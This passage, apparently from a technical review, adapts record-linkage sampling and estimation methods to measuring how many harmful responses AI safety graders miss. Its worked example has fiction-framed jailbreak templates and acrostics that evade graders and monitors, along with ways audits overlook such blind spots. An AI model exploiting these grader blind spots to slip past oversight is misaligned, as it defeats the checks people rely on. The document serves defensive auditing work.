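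However, a pilot of 30 is too small for rare errors. Thomson and Wray judge the pilot by its absolute margin of error, but a margin of a few percentage points is of little use when the true rate is 0.21%. On the example log, 30 fiction responses would include about nine misses, but 30 ordinary responses would include no misses in 94% of pilots. The estimated S for the ordinary responses would then be zero, and Neyman allocation would assign every remaining review to the fiction templates.

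An auditor can avoid this by adding one imaginary miss and one imaginary correct label to each group's pilot results. With nine real misses among the fiction responses and none among the others, the allocation becomes 26 and 474, and the standard deviation is about 270 misses. That is still much closer to the ideal 237 than to the 394 of a simple random sample, even though the assumed rate for ordinary responses is about fifteen times too high. So a rough guess is often enough, as long as it doesn't put the rate in a large group at zero. (Designs that keep changing the sample while the review goes on raise separate problems.)

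### Reviewing the ambiguous records

Lam and colleagues' framework sets a margin of error for each kind of pair, whereas Neyman allocation aims at a single total. The separate margins make the results useful for particular bands or groups of people as well. The framework sorts pairs by band, pattern of agreeing fields, gender, and how ambiguous the records are. A record is ambiguous if it has several plausible partners. The researchers measure this with conditional perplexity, the exponential of the entropy of the match probabilities, which is about the number of plausible partners. A record with two equally likely partners has a perplexity of 2. Ambiguous records get tighter margins and therefore more reviews.

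Lam and colleagues tested two versions of their design on a file of 50,000 records, using the known matches in place of clerks' answers. The larger version covered 22.9% of the 478,307 candidate pairs, and the budget version covered 7.2%. The average error in the estimated overall match rate was 4.24 percentage points for the larger version and 9.32 for the budget version. In the worst band, the errors were 11.4 and 23.3 points, respectively. The researchers present the larger errors as a trade-off for reviewing fewer pairs.

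Sampling noise can't account for errors of this size. The larger design reviewed about 109,000 pairs on average, and a simple random sample that big would typically be off by about 0.1 points. A simple random sample of 34,000 pairs, the size of the budget design, would typically be off by about 0.2 points. The errors also hardly changed between random samples. Across five repetitions, the largest error was 4.28 points for the larger design and 9.36 for the budget design, almost the same as the averages. Both designs must be biased, although the published estimator is unbiased.

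Only 0.96% of pairs in the second-lowest band are matches, but the budget design's estimate was off by almost 10 points, so it must have been far too high. The same is true of the next two bands. Pooling the reviewed pairs without scaling each group up to its true size could explain these errors, as it does the precision of 0.95 from the invented linkage, though another mistake might have the same effect. Either way, the figures of 4.24 and 9.32 points are weak evidence of how well ambiguity-aware review works when the weighting is right.

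### Using a model without having to trust it

Groups are a fairly crude way to use what a linkage program knows, since they treat all pairs in a band alike. Dasylva (2018), in *Design-Based Estimation with Record-Linked Administrative Files and a Clerical Review Sample*, uses a prediction for every pair and then corrects the predictions with the reviewed sample. Applied to misses, the estimator is

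estimated misses = Σ m̂ᵢ over all unflagged items + Σ (mᵢ − m̂ᵢ)/πᵢ over reviewed items

where m̂ᵢ is the predicted probability that item i is a miss, mᵢ is 1 if reviewers find that it is one and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the item's chance of being in the sample. The first sum is the model's answer. The second estimates how far that answer is wrong. If the predictions don't use the review results, the estimator is unbiased however bad the model is. A bad model only makes it less precise.

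With a simple random sample of 500 unflagged responses from the example log and no model, the estimated number of misses has a standard deviation of 394. Using a model that predicts a 30% chance of a miss for fiction responses and 0.2% for the rest would reduce the standard deviation to about 348. If the model mistakenly assigned the 30% to 2,000 ordinary responses, the standard deviation would rise to about 437, but the estimate would still be right on average.

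An auditor can limit the error a bad model adds by fitting a straight line that relates its predictions to the observed rates. Because the line is fitted to the reviewed sample, the estimator is no longer exactly unbiased. It is still design-consistent, which means it approaches the true value as the sample grows, whether or not the model is correct.

Dasylva's *Design-based Estimation with Record-Linked Administrative Files* (2014) tested these estimators on simulated files. With random sampling and a wrong model, the uncorrected predictions did worse than using no model in two of four cases, while the corrected ones did much better than either. With Neyman allocation, all the estimators had errors of 5% to 8%, whether or not the model was right.

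The figures for random sampling look wrong, however. Dasylva reports errors of 91% to 97% for the estimator without a model. But the sample from each group had 1,000 pairs, of which 7% to 13% would be matches under the published settings, so the error should be about 8% to 12%. Neyman allocation probably helped in these simulations, but by much less than Dasylva suggests. The consistency result is mathematical and doesn't depend on the simulations.

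### Record pairs compared with graded responses

All of these formulas also work for safety audits. How much they help an auditor depends on how similar the graded responses are to record pairs.

Whether two records belong to the same person is a matter of fact, but clerks may be unable to tell. *Quality assessment in data linkage*, a guide on the British government's website, notes that the quality of the available data limits what clerical review can establish. An identity number can sometimes settle the question, and in a synthetic file the generator's own records do. Whether a response is harmful, by contrast, depends on a written policy, as with the sentence about smoking in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. A grader's recall can therefore change when the policy changes, even if the grader's labels stay the same.

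Match weights also seem to rank pairs much better than graders rank responses produced under attack. In Lam and colleagues' file, the share of true matches rose with each band, from 0.17% in the lowest to 99.99% in the highest. The match probabilities were badly off, though. The program gave pairs in the sixth band an average probability of 2%, but 71% of them were matches. By contrast, the grader JailJudge ranked the Llama responses in Schwinn and colleagues' study little better than chance, although those responses were an unusually hard selection.

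Weight bands work because missed matches tend to lie just below the cutoff. A grader that fails to detect harm in fiction may give those responses very low harm scores, which puts them in the lowest band with ordinary harmless ones. Suppose the auditor of the example log divides the unflagged responses into two bands by score. The 8,000 with the highest scores contain 160 misses, and the other 90,000 contain 640, including all 600 from the fiction templates. Even with the correct miss rates for both bands, Neyman allocation gives a standard deviation of 388 misses, only slightly below the 394 for a simple random sample. If the auditor trusts the scores and assumes a miss rate of 0.05% in the lower band, the standard deviation rises to about 430. An auditor who follows the linkage practice of leaving out the lowest band would estimate 160 misses and a recall of 0.91, when the true recall is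 0.67.

Blocking is less of a problem in safety audits, however, because the grader has labelled every response in the log and the auditor can sample from all the unflagged ones. In the example log, one in 122 of those is a miss, which is rare but common enough for a random sample to find. The audit loses this advantage if something removes responses before anyone can sample them. This happens if the system keeps only the responses that a first filter passes on, if a keyword search selects the responses, like the one Zeng and colleagues used to find mistreatment, or if reviewers read only the transcripts that a monitor rates highly. In each case, the auditor should draw some items from outside the selection, which is much easier than in record linkage.

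The groups where linkage goes wrong are also fairly predictable. Records with missing ages or from hard-to-count areas can be identified before anyone reviews a pair, and they are likely to cause errors in the next linkage too. Some features that affect graders are also visible in the data, such as the language of a request or the attack method in a test set. Others are not recorded in live traffic, so the auditor would need a program to detect them. The program doesn't have to be very accurate. If it recognised only 80% of the fiction responses in the example log, and flagged nothing else by mistake, the standard deviation under Neyman allocation would be about 281 misses, compared with 237 for perfect recognition.

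This assumes that the auditor has thought of fiction as a category. If these templates were spread evenly over languages and topics, Neyman allocation wouldn't help an auditor who stratified only by those two find them, and it could do worse than a simple random sample by concentrating on the wrong groups. Sampling in proportion to group size is safer for an auditor who doesn't know where the misses are, because it is rarely less accurate than simple random sampling.

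## How can rare missed cases be sampled without biasing the estimate?

Reviewers who read unflagged responses at random spend nearly all their time on harmless ones. An auditor may prefer to give them suspicious responses, such as those that scored just below the cutoff or that a second grader flagged. The reviewers will find more misses, but the sample will no longer represent the log. The estimate can still be unbiased if the auditor knows each response's chance of selection and corrects for it.

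### Weighting each item by its chance of selection

The standard correction comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson. Each reviewed item counts as one divided by its chance of selection:

estimated misses = Σ mᵢ/πᵢ over reviewed items

This is Dasylva's model-assisted estimator without the model. mᵢ is again 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the item's chance of selection. A miss that had a 10% chance of selection counts as ten misses. It enters one audit in ten and adds ten when it does, so it adds one on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased however the errors cluster, even if the auditor had bad reasons for suspecting some items more than others. But the auditor has to know every πᵢ, and none of them can be zero.

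Scaling up the bands of match weight is a special case, in which πᵢ is the share of the band that clerks review.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a single audit. If the auditor selects items independently of each other, the variance of the estimated number of misses is

Var = Σ (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ over all misses in the log

A miss with a 1 in 10 chance of selection adds 9 to this sum, while a miss with a 1 in 475 chance adds 474. Oversampling suspicious items therefore helps only if most of the misses are among them.

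### Raw percentages from an uneven sample

Suppose the auditor of the example log ranks the 98,000 unflagged responses by the grader's harm score. The top 3,000 contain all 200 ordinary misses. The 600 fiction misses have very low scores, so they are among the other 95,000. Reviewers read 300 of the top 3,000, or 10%, and 200 of the other 95,000.

On average they find 20 misses in the first group and 1.26 in the second. The raw miss rate is 21.3 out of 500, or 4.3%, about five times the true rate of 0.82%. Applied to all 98,000 unflagged responses, it would give about 4,170 misses and a recall of 0.28. With 450 reviews in the first group and 50 in the second, the raw rate would have been 6.1% for the same grader and log. The raw rate depends on how the auditor divided the reviews, so it doesn't estimate any property of the log. Weighting the first group's misses by 10 and the second's by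 475 gives 20 × 10 + 1.26 × 475, or 800 misses, which is the correct total.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), a study of safety failures in language models, includes a human audit of 240 responses. The researchers oversampled responses on which automatic graders disagreed, and they balanced successful attacks against failed ones. They rightly warn that the proportions of labels in this sample do not estimate the attack success rate. After excluding ambiguous responses, they also report that GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 of 132 responses (78%) and Llama Guard on 102 (77%). These agreement rates come from the same sample, so they do not estimate how often the graders would match human labels across all responses.

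When two graders disagree about whether a response is harmful, exactly one of them is right, so their average accuracy on disagreements is 50%, however good they are. Suppose two graders disagree on 10% of a log and are both right on 95% of the rest. Their average accuracy on the whole log is 90.5%, but it would appear to be 72.5% in an audit where half the responses are disagreements. An auditor who picks at random among the disagreements can still tell which grader is better, because the graders' accuracies differ only on those responses. To estimate either grader's accuracy, the auditor would need to know how many agreements and disagreements the log contained and how many of each people read.

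Reviewing only the disagreements is worse, because responses on which the graders agree have no chance of selection. Suppose a second grader catches 150 of the first grader's 200 ordinary misses in the example log, but none of its 600 misses in fiction. Reviewers who read every disagreement would find only those 150 misses and estimate recall at 0.91. Weighting can't correct this estimate, because the sample could not have included any fiction responses. The acrostics in Yang and colleagues' benchmark are a real example of misses that graders share.

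### How OASIS chooses what to review

An auditor doesn't have to fix the chances of selection before the audit starts. Marchant and Rubinstein (2017), in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*, describe an algorithm that changes them as reviewers' labels come in. (Entity resolution is another name for record matching.) It works as follows:

1. Sort the record pairs by match score and cut them into strata. About 30 to 60 strata worked well for most of their datasets. The low-scoring strata are very large and the high-scoring ones very small.
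2. Guess the match rate in each stratum from its average score. The guess counts as a certain number of imaginary labels, and the real ones are added to them as they arrive. The running estimate is the number of matches divided by the number of labels, real and imaginary.
3. Give each stratum a probability for the next draw. If the program rejected every pair in a stratum, this probability is proportional to the size of the stratum times the square root of its estimated match rate. For strata with links, it also depends on the share of pairs that the program linked and on the current estimate of the F-measure (defined below).
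4. Mix in a small share ε of purely random draws, so that no stratum's probability falls to zero.
5. Draw a stratum, then a random pair from it, and ask a reviewer whether the two records match. The label's weight, w, is the stratum's share of all pairs divided by its probability in this draw. A stratum with 95% of the pairs and a 10% chance has a weight of 9.5.
6. Update the estimates and go back to step 3.

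The algorithm estimates the F-measure, a general form of F1:

F = Σ wℓℓ̂ / [α Σ wℓ̂ + (1 − α) Σ wℓ]

where ℓ is 1 if the reviewer says that the pair matches, ℓ̂ is 1 if the program linked it, and the sums run over all draws. Setting α to 1 gives precision, 0 gives recall, and ½ gives F1. For a low match rate, the square root in step 3 is almost the same as the standard deviation of a single label. Among rejected pairs, OASIS is therefore close to a Neyman allocation that keeps revising its assumed rates.

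Marchant and Rubinstein tested OASIS on five public record-matching datasets of products, restaurants and scientific citations, using the known matches to supply labels instead of reviewers. They ran every method 1,000 times on random subsets of 54,000 to 676,000 pairs. On data with about 3,000 non-matches for each match, OASIS needed up to 83% fewer labels than existing methods to reach the same accuracy. It worked even on a product dataset where the matching program found only 18.5% of the true matches.

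The saving shrank when matches were less rare. OASIS was only competitive on a citation dataset with 48 non-matches per match, and it made practically no difference on a set of tweets with two equally common classes. The example log has about 41 harmless responses per harmful one, which is close to the citation dataset's ratio. Live traffic with one harmful turn in 1,800 would be closer to the datasets where the savings were large. In *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), the same two researchers extend the approach to other metrics and to data with a million or more majority items per minority item.

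They also prove that the OASIS estimate converges to the true value as the number of draws grows. The proof relies on three conditions:

- Every pair that could affect the result has a chance above zero at every draw.
- The weights can't grow without limit.
- A reviewer's answer depends only on the pair, not on when or why the algorithm selected it.

The random draws in step 4 ensure the first two, because they cap every weight at 1/ε. The proof holds however wrong the match scores are, and even if the errors cluster, but it doesn't establish how many labels are enough. In one run on about 54,000 pairs, the estimated match rates settled after about 4,000 labels and the draw probabilities after about 8,500.

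### Misses with low scores

The audit of 300 high-scoring and 200 other responses shows what can happen with fewer labels. It divides the reviews about as OASIS would if the scores implied only three misses among the 95,000 low-scoring responses instead of 600. Each miss that reviewers find there counts as 475. If the auditor knows the number of caught responses and happens to estimate the 200 ordinary misses exactly, the results are:

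| Misses found in the 200 reviews | Probability | Estimated total misses | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 200 | 0.89 |
| One | 36% | 675 | 0.70 |
| Two | 23% | 1,150 | 0.58 |
| Three or more | 13% | 1,625 or more | 0.50 or lower |

The true recall is 0.667. The estimated number of misses is right on average, but ignoring some noise in the count of ordinary misses, a single audit can't produce an estimate between 675 and 1,150.

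When an audit finds no misses in the low-scoring group, the usual variance formula also greatly understates the uncertainty. It gives that group a variance of zero, so the whole standard error, about 41 misses, comes from the top 3,000, and the interval for recall runs from about 0.85 to 0.93. By the rule of three, however, finding no misses in 200 reviews is compatible with a miss rate of up to 1.5%, or 1,425 misses among the 95,000, which would mean a recall of about 0.50.

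How well the design works depends entirely on the scores:

| Reviews of the top 3,000 and of the rest | Standard deviation if all 800 misses are in the top 3,000 | Standard deviation if 600 are in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 300 and 200 | 73 misses | 534 misses |
| 150 and 350 | 106 misses | 407 misses |
| Simple random sample of 500 | 394 misses | 394 misses |

If the scores are good, oversampling the top 3,000 is more than five times as accurate as a simple random sample. With confident misses, it is considerably less accurate than the random sample. The middle row looks like the best choice for an auditor who doesn't know how good the scores are, because it keeps most of the gain when they are good and is almost as accurate as random sampling when they are not.

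Updating the probabilities during the audit helps if reviewers find a low-scoring miss early, because the algorithm then sends them more responses of that kind. But if the first reviews find none, the estimated miss rate falls and even fewer later reviews go to low-scoring responses. The random draws in step 4 are too rare to prevent this at the ε of 0.001 that Marchant and Rubinstein used in their tests. In the example log, only about one draw in 167,000 would be a purely random draw that finds a fiction miss. An auditor with a few hundred reviews should use a much larger ε, perhaps one half.

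### Sampling whole entity groups

Statisticians can also avoid searching for rare matching pairs by sampling people instead. The website PatentsView groups United States patent records by inventor, although patents carry no inventor number. Binette, York and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Performance of Entity Resolution Algorithms*, audited these groupings by drawing records at random and having staff find every other record of the same inventor. This produced a sample of inventors with their complete sets of records, in which each inventor's chance of selection was proportional to their number of records.

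Computing precision only on the records in such a sample is badly misleading. Suppose an inventor has four records, and the program has put three of them in one group with two records of somebody else. The program made three links among the inventor's records, all correct, so precision looks like 100%. It also made six false links to the other person's records, but those records will rarely be in the sample. Binette and colleagues count each false link as one half, because it would also appear if the other person were drawn. The precision for this inventor is 3 / (3 + 6/2), or 50%. To combine inventors, they divide each one's counts by the size of the group, which corrects for its chance of selection.

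In a simulation, they treated PatentsView's existing groups as the truth and moved some of the records to wrong groups. They then drew samples of 100, 200 and 400 groups, 100 times each, and compared three estimators. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) of each with 100 groups and with 400:

| True precision | Naive | Weighted, with outgoing links | Weighted by record |
|---|---|---|---|
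| About 0.90 | 0.099, then 0.099 | 0.045, then 0.021 | 0.294, then 0.169 |
| About 0.80 | 0.195, then 0.195 | 0.041, then 0.026 | 0.260, then 0.150 |
| About 0.63 | 0.366, then 0.365 | 0.063, then 0.034 | 0.207, then 0.117 |

The naive estimate was nearly 1 every time, whatever the true precision, and larger samples did not improve it. Binette and colleagues call it "entirely uninformative". The second estimator, which includes outgoing links, was accurate. The third also had valid weights and was nearly unbiased, but it was so noisy that it sometimes exceeded 1. It divides an estimated number of correct links by the known total number of links, so an unusually large group in the sample raises only the numerator. In the second estimator, such a group raises both the numerator and the denominator, so much of the error cancels.

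The naive recall estimate did well in the same simulation, because a missed match always lies inside one person's group. On the real data, two staff members independently reviewed the same 100 inventors. Their reviews gave precision estimates of 88% and 87% and recall estimates of 95% and 96%, whereas precision had looked almost perfect on earlier benchmarks. These estimates may still be slightly too high, since the staff started from the program's own groups and probably overlooked some errors. The estimators can also become inaccurate when a few groups are very large.

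In *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems*, Binette, Baek and colleagues (2024) turned this into a general procedure. Its main advantage is that an auditor can classify many pairs by finding one complete group. In a database of 1,000,010 records, finding all ten that belong to one person identifies 45 matching pairs and 10 million non-matching ones. The auditor therefore doesn't need a complicated scheme for sampling pairs, and can reuse the sample to test other programs.

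The equivalent in a safety audit is to draw a response at random and then review every response to the same template, or every turn of the same conversation. This design also needs weights. Suppose a log has 1,000 conversations of two turns with a miss rate of 1%, and 100 conversations of twenty turns with a miss rate of 5%. Each group has 2,000 turns, so the overall rate is 3%. If the auditor draws turns at random and reviewers read the whole conversation each time, each long conversation is ten times as likely to be selected as each short one, and it adds ten times as many turns to the sample. The raw miss rate would be about 4.6%. Dividing each conversation's counts by its length corrects the estimate to 3%.

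However, sampling whole groups doesn't save labelling here as it does with entity groups. Knowing that ten records belong to one person determines the labels of millions of pairs, but labelling one response doesn't determine the labels of others from the same template. People still have to read each response, and clustering makes each additional one less informative. Reading whole groups makes more sense for conversations, where a reviewer often has to read the earlier turns anyway to judge the last one.

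Auditors may also want to read a whole template only after a random review has found a miss in it. This is a good way to find a type of miss that nobody had named, but the extra misses need their own weights. If one fiction miss leads reviewers to a template with 150 misses, adding all 150 to the results of 500 random reviews would greatly inflate the miss rate. A random sample of 500 has about a 54% chance of including at least one of them, so the template's misses should count as 150/0.54, or about 280. It is simpler to leave the follow-up reviews out of the estimate and use them only to repair the grader.

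### Audits that can stop at any time

Auditors may also check the results as they arrive and stop when the results seem good enough. With ordinary methods, this biases the estimate. Suppose an auditor of the example log knows the number of caught responses, reviews unflagged ones at random in batches of 100, and plans to stop after any batch that leaves the estimated recall above 80%. About 44% of such audits would stop after the first batch, because the auditor would have found no misses and the estimated recall would be 100%.

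Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, propose an auditing method that can be stopped at any point. Several language-model graders score every item in a stream. For each new item, the method uses these scores and all earlier human labels to set the chance of human review, which never falls below a fixed minimum. This chance is proportional to the estimated standard deviation of the human label, as in Neyman allocation, but applied to single items. The method weights each human label by one over the item's chance of review, following the Horvitz-Thompson rule. It also uses the graders' scores for all items, reviewed or not, to reduce the variance, which is a form of prediction-powered inference.

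The interval comes from a betting argument. For each possible value of the mean human label, the program keeps a balance that starts at 1 and can't go below zero, and it bets against that value on each new item. If the value is the true mean, the bets are fair, so the balance has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The interval consists of all values whose balance is still below 20. It therefore has at least a 95% chance of containing the true mean throughout the audit, no matter when the auditor chooses to stop.

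In a simulation with three graders and 10,000 items, Gao and colleagues' method needed an average of 620 human labels to produce an interval 0.10 wide. The best competing method needed 734, and a method that gave every item an equal chance of being picked needed 880. With the rest of their method unchanged, picking the items on which the graders disagreed was markedly worse than picking at random.

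In another simulation, all three graders failed together on about 8% of the items because their response to a hidden feature was reversed. The interval kept its nominal coverage, and the method still needed the fewest labels. Coverage comes from the random selection of items for review, so it doesn't depend on the graders being accurate or independent. But 8% of 10,000 items is 800, and people would review about 160 of those at the average audit rate of 20%. In contrast, a random audit of 500 unflagged responses in the example log finds about three fiction misses. The simulation is good evidence that a shared blind spot doesn't invalidate the interval, but it doesn't show how many reviews a narrow interval would require when the blind spot is rare.

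The true means in the method's published tests were between 0.50 and 0.62, while misses make up 0.8% of the example log. The method also estimates a single mean and recall is a ratio, so an auditor would need one interval for the share of responses that are harmful and caught, and another for the share that are harmful and missed. If the 97.5% intervals were 1.5% to 1.7% for the caught share and 0.4% to 1.6% for the missed share, recall would lie between 0.48 and 0.81 with at least 95% confidence.

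*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method with a different aim. It uses a weak grader to choose responses for human review so that at most a set share of the unsafe ones go unreviewed. On a benchmark of 7,040 responses, the share of unsafe responses that went unreviewed was close to the target. However, people had labelled 30% of the responses in that benchmark unsafe, and 21% in a second one, so neither resembles live traffic.

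Gao and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the items are independent draws from one unchanging population, so whether it covers clustered errors depends on the order in which items arrive. If an auditor draws responses at random from a fixed log, the draws are independent even when the errors in the log cluster, and the guarantee holds for that log. In their tests on real data, Gao and colleagues drew each stream at random from a fixed collection.

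If auditors read live traffic in order of arrival, the interval may exclude the true rate more than 5% of the time. When one user sends ten fiction-framed requests in a row, a miss on the first makes a miss on the second more likely, so the bets are no longer fair. Reading the example log template by template would have the same effect. If the fiction templates came last, the interval could settle near the ordinary miss rate of 0.2% and exclude the true rate before anyone had read a fiction response.

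The guarantee also doesn't cover new templates when the items are single responses from an existing log. To cover them, the auditor could draw templates at random and treat each as one item, using the share of misses among a few of its responses as the human label. The draws would then be independent, and the interval would hold for the average miss rate across templates of the same general kind. Each template would count as only one observation, no matter how many of its responses people read.

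## Can error rates be estimated with little or no human review?

All the estimates so far depend on people reading a random sample, which takes a lot of work when errors are rare. Statisticians have therefore been trying since the 1960s to calculate linkage errors from the records themselves. Their methods replace the reviewers with a statistical model, so the accuracy of the results depends on the model's assumptions.

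### Error rates from field agreements

The oldest of these methods comes from the theory behind most linkage programs. Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969), describe each pair of records by a pattern γ of agreements and disagreements, such as "same surname, same date of birth, different postcode". Let m(γ) be the probability of the pattern if the records belong to one person, and u(γ) its probability if they don't. The match weight is the logarithm of m(γ)/u(γ), and the error rates are sums:

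share of matches missed = Σ m(γ) over rejected patterns

share of non-matches linked = Σ u(γ) over linked patterns

Ten fields give more than a thousand agreement patterns, too many to estimate one by one. Fellegi and Sunter therefore assume conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether a pair is a match, agreement on one field doesn't help predict agreement on another. Then m(γ) and u(γ) are each a product with one factor per field.

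With this assumption, an analyst needs no labels. Three fields give seven observable frequencies: how often pairs agree on each field, on each combination of two fields, and on all three. There are also seven unknowns (the number of matches, and m and u for each field), so the equations have a solution.

The independence assumption greatly affects the error rates. Suppose a program links two records if they agree on at least two of surname, date of birth and postcode, and that matching records agree on each field 90% of the time. If the fields agree independently, the program misses 0.1³ + 3 × 0.9 × 0.1², or 2.8%, of the matches. But people often change their surname and address together when they marry. If the 10% whose surnames differ are the same 10% whose postcodes differ, the program misses all of them, and the miss rate is 10%, even though each field still agrees 90% of the time.

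Non-matching pairs have the same problem. Resnick (2017) points out that two strangers with the same first name are more likely than average to share a surname, because names vary by ethnicity.

Fellegi and Sunter warned that dependence could seriously affect the estimated probabilities, but they believed the linkage itself would hold up well. Belin's *Proposed Improvement in Computer Matching Techniques* supports both statements. It compared the false-match rate that the operator requested with the rate that clerks found in a 1986 test census of Los Angeles. When the operator asked for at most 1% false matches, 6.0% of the links were false, and when the operator asked for at most 0.001%, 2.2% were false. The weights still ranked the pairs usefully, since the strictest cutoff linked 14,175 records with only 95 errors, but the estimated probabilities were wrong by orders of magnitude.

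### Calibration on earlier labelled data

If the probabilities are wrong, one can try to correct them with pairs that clerks have already labelled in an earlier project. Belin and Rubin (1995), in *A Method for Calibrating False-Match Rates in Record Linkage*, treat the observed match weights as a mixture of two distributions, one for true matches and one for false ones. The earlier data provide the shapes of the two distributions, and the new weights determine how much of each the mixture contains. After a transformation that is meant to make both distributions normal, the false-match rate above a cutoff C is

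λ[1 − Φ((C_F − μ_F)/σ_F)] / {λ[1 − Φ((C_F − μ_F)/σ_F)] + (1 − λ)[1 − Φ((C_T − μ_T)/σ_T)]}

where λ is the share of false matches in the mixture, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the false (F) or true (T) component. C_F and C_T are the cutoff after each component's transformation.

The key assumption is that the shapes carry over from the old data to the new. Belin tried an early version on data from two cities. Using labels from Los Angeles, he predicted a false-match rate of 1.96% in St Louis at a cutoff that linked 73.5% of the records, and the observed rate was 1.91%. Using labels from St Louis, he predicted a rate of 3.30% in Los Angeles at a cutoff that linked the same share, but the observed rate was 0.77%.

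The United States Census Bureau later had less success. In *Estimating Record Linkage False Match Rate for the Person Identification Validation System*, Layne, Wagner and Rothhaas (2014) used Social Security numbers instead of clerks to check which links were correct. For a search by name and date of birth, the model estimated a false-match rate of 4.05% on Medicare records, where the observed rate was 0.18%, and 1.67% on a commercial file, where the observed rate was 6.60%. Layne and colleagues took the shapes from the same records on which they tested the model, so a change of data can't explain these errors. They attribute them to the weights, which formed spikes that no transformation made normal.

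Other model-based estimators also concentrate on precision. Chipperfield, Hansen and Rossiter (2018), in *Estimating Precision and Recall for Deterministic and Probabilistic Record Linkage*, propose one that works for programs that follow fixed rules as well as for those that use match weights, and report that it performs well. Dasylva, Goussanou and Nambeu (2024), in *Models of linkage error for capture-recapture estimation without clerical reviews*, class it among the log-linear mixtures. In a model of this class, a share π of all pairs are matches, and

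precision = π Σ m(γ) / [π Σ m(γ) + (1 − π) Σ u(γ)]

with both sums over the patterns that the program links. The formula needs only a list of those patterns, so it doesn't matter whether a rule or a weight selected them. The analyst does have to specify which fields may depend on each other.

A safety auditor gains little from a model that estimates only precision, since recall is the expensive part.

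### Adding up a grader's probabilities

Block (2018), in *Decision Rules and Error-Rate Estimation for Record Linkage Using a Probability Model*, gives formulas for both kinds of error in Canada's register of electors. If Pᵢ is the probability that pair i is a match, then

false links ≈ Σ (1 − Pᵢ) over accepted pairs

missed matches ≈ Σ Pᵢ over rejected pairs

Block gets the probabilities from dates of birth. In a sample of 49,000 register entries, 98.77% of the dates were correct, while a typical date agrees with that of a random elector 0.01% of the time. If half of the pairs in a group agree on date of birth, the share of matches in that group is (0.5 − 0.0001)/(0.9877 − 0.0001), or about 51%. This assumes that different people share a date of birth only by chance, which is false for twins. Block left the comparison with other methods to later work.

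Many safety graders also output a score between 0 and 1, which can be used as Pᵢ. The score has to be calibrated, meaning that, for example, 30% of responses with a score of 0.3 are harmful. An auditor can then add up the scores of the unflagged responses to get the expected number of misses, without anyone reading them.

Suppose the auditor of the example log calibrates the scores on ordinary prompts, using labels from an earlier project. The log has 96,000 unflagged responses from ordinary templates, with 200 misses among them, so their scores add up to about 200. The 2,000 fiction responses get the same low scores on average, 200/96,000 or 0.21%, because the grader detects nothing unusual in them. They add about 4. The estimated recall is

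1,600 / (1,600 + 204) = 0.89

The true recall is 0.667. Of the fiction responses, 30% are harmful, so the scores for fiction are too low by a factor of about 140. The same scores estimate precision correctly, because over the flagged responses they add up to 1,600, which is 80% of the number flagged. An auditor who checked calibration on the flagged responses would find it excellent.

Calibrating the scores on the whole log would remove the error, but that requires labeling enough fiction responses to show that the scores are wrong there, which is the labeling the method was supposed to avoid. Belin and Rubin's mixture model has the same weakness. The fiction misses have scores typical of harmless responses, so the fitted model would put them in the harmless component.

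### Two graders and capture-recapture

Another approach uses a second grader to find out how much the first one misses. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a first catch, releasing it, and checking how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. Statistical offices do the same with a census and a follow-up survey. If the two sources A and B are independent, the estimated total is

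N = (number in A × number in B) / (number in both)

and the share of the total that A covers is the number in both divided by the number in B. For graders, this share is A's recall.

Let A be the grader of the example log and B another grader, which catches 85% of harmful responses to ordinary prompts but only 5% of the fiction-framed ones. Within each kind of prompt, their errors are independent. People check everything that either grader flagged, so the auditor can leave out the false alarms:

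| | Harmful | Caught by A | Caught by B | Caught by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,800 | 1,600 | 1,530 | 1,360 |
| Fiction | 600 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 2,400 | 1,600 | 1,560 | 1,360 |

The estimated recall of A is 1,360/1,560, or 0.872, and the estimated number of harmful responses is 1,600 × 1,560/1,360, or about 1,835. The true figures are 0.667 and 2,400.

The error comes from how B does on the responses that A missed. B caught 85% of the 1,600 that A caught. Capture-recapture assumes that B also caught 85% of A's misses. B found 200 of those, 170 ordinary ones and 30 in fiction, so the formula infers 200/0.85, or about 235 misses in total. But A missed 800, of which B caught only 25%, because three quarters of them are fiction responses that B can hardly detect either. The harder A's misses are for B, the fewer of them turn up, and the better A looks:

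| Share of A's misses that B is assumed to catch | Estimated misses | Estimated recall of A |
|---|---|---|
| 85% (independence) | 235 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 400 | 0.80 |
| 25% (true value) | 800 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 0.44 |

Nothing in the two graders' labels shows which row is right.

The estimate would be correct if just one of the graders caught the same share of every type, which Dasylva and colleagues list among the standard assumptions of capture-recapture. If B caught 85% of the fiction responses too, the estimate of A's recall would be 1,360/2,040, or 0.667. If B instead caught 95% of the harmful fiction but only half of the ordinary harm, the estimate would be too low, at 800/1,470, or 0.54. An auditor who picks a second grader with different weaknesses could get this result. But graders' errors have overlapped wherever researchers measured them, so an estimate that is too high seems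 more likely.

Leaving the false alarms in creates another error. If B raised 400 false alarms and A shared almost none of them, the estimate for A would drop to about 1,360/1,960, or 0.69, which is close to the true value only because the two errors happen to cancel.

### Three or more graders

With three graders, an auditor can in principle do without human labels altogether. Dawid and Skene published a model for this in 1979, originally for human observers whose accuracy nobody could check. It is the best-known example of a latent class model, in which the true label is a hidden class that has to be inferred from the observed ones. The probability of any combination of labels is

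π × Π P(label of grader j | harmful) + (1 − π) × Π P(label of grader j | harmless)

where π is now the share of harmful responses and Π multiplies over graders. This is the Fellegi-Sunter model with graders in place of fields. Three graders give seven free frequencies for seven unknowns: the prevalence, three recalls and three false positive rates.

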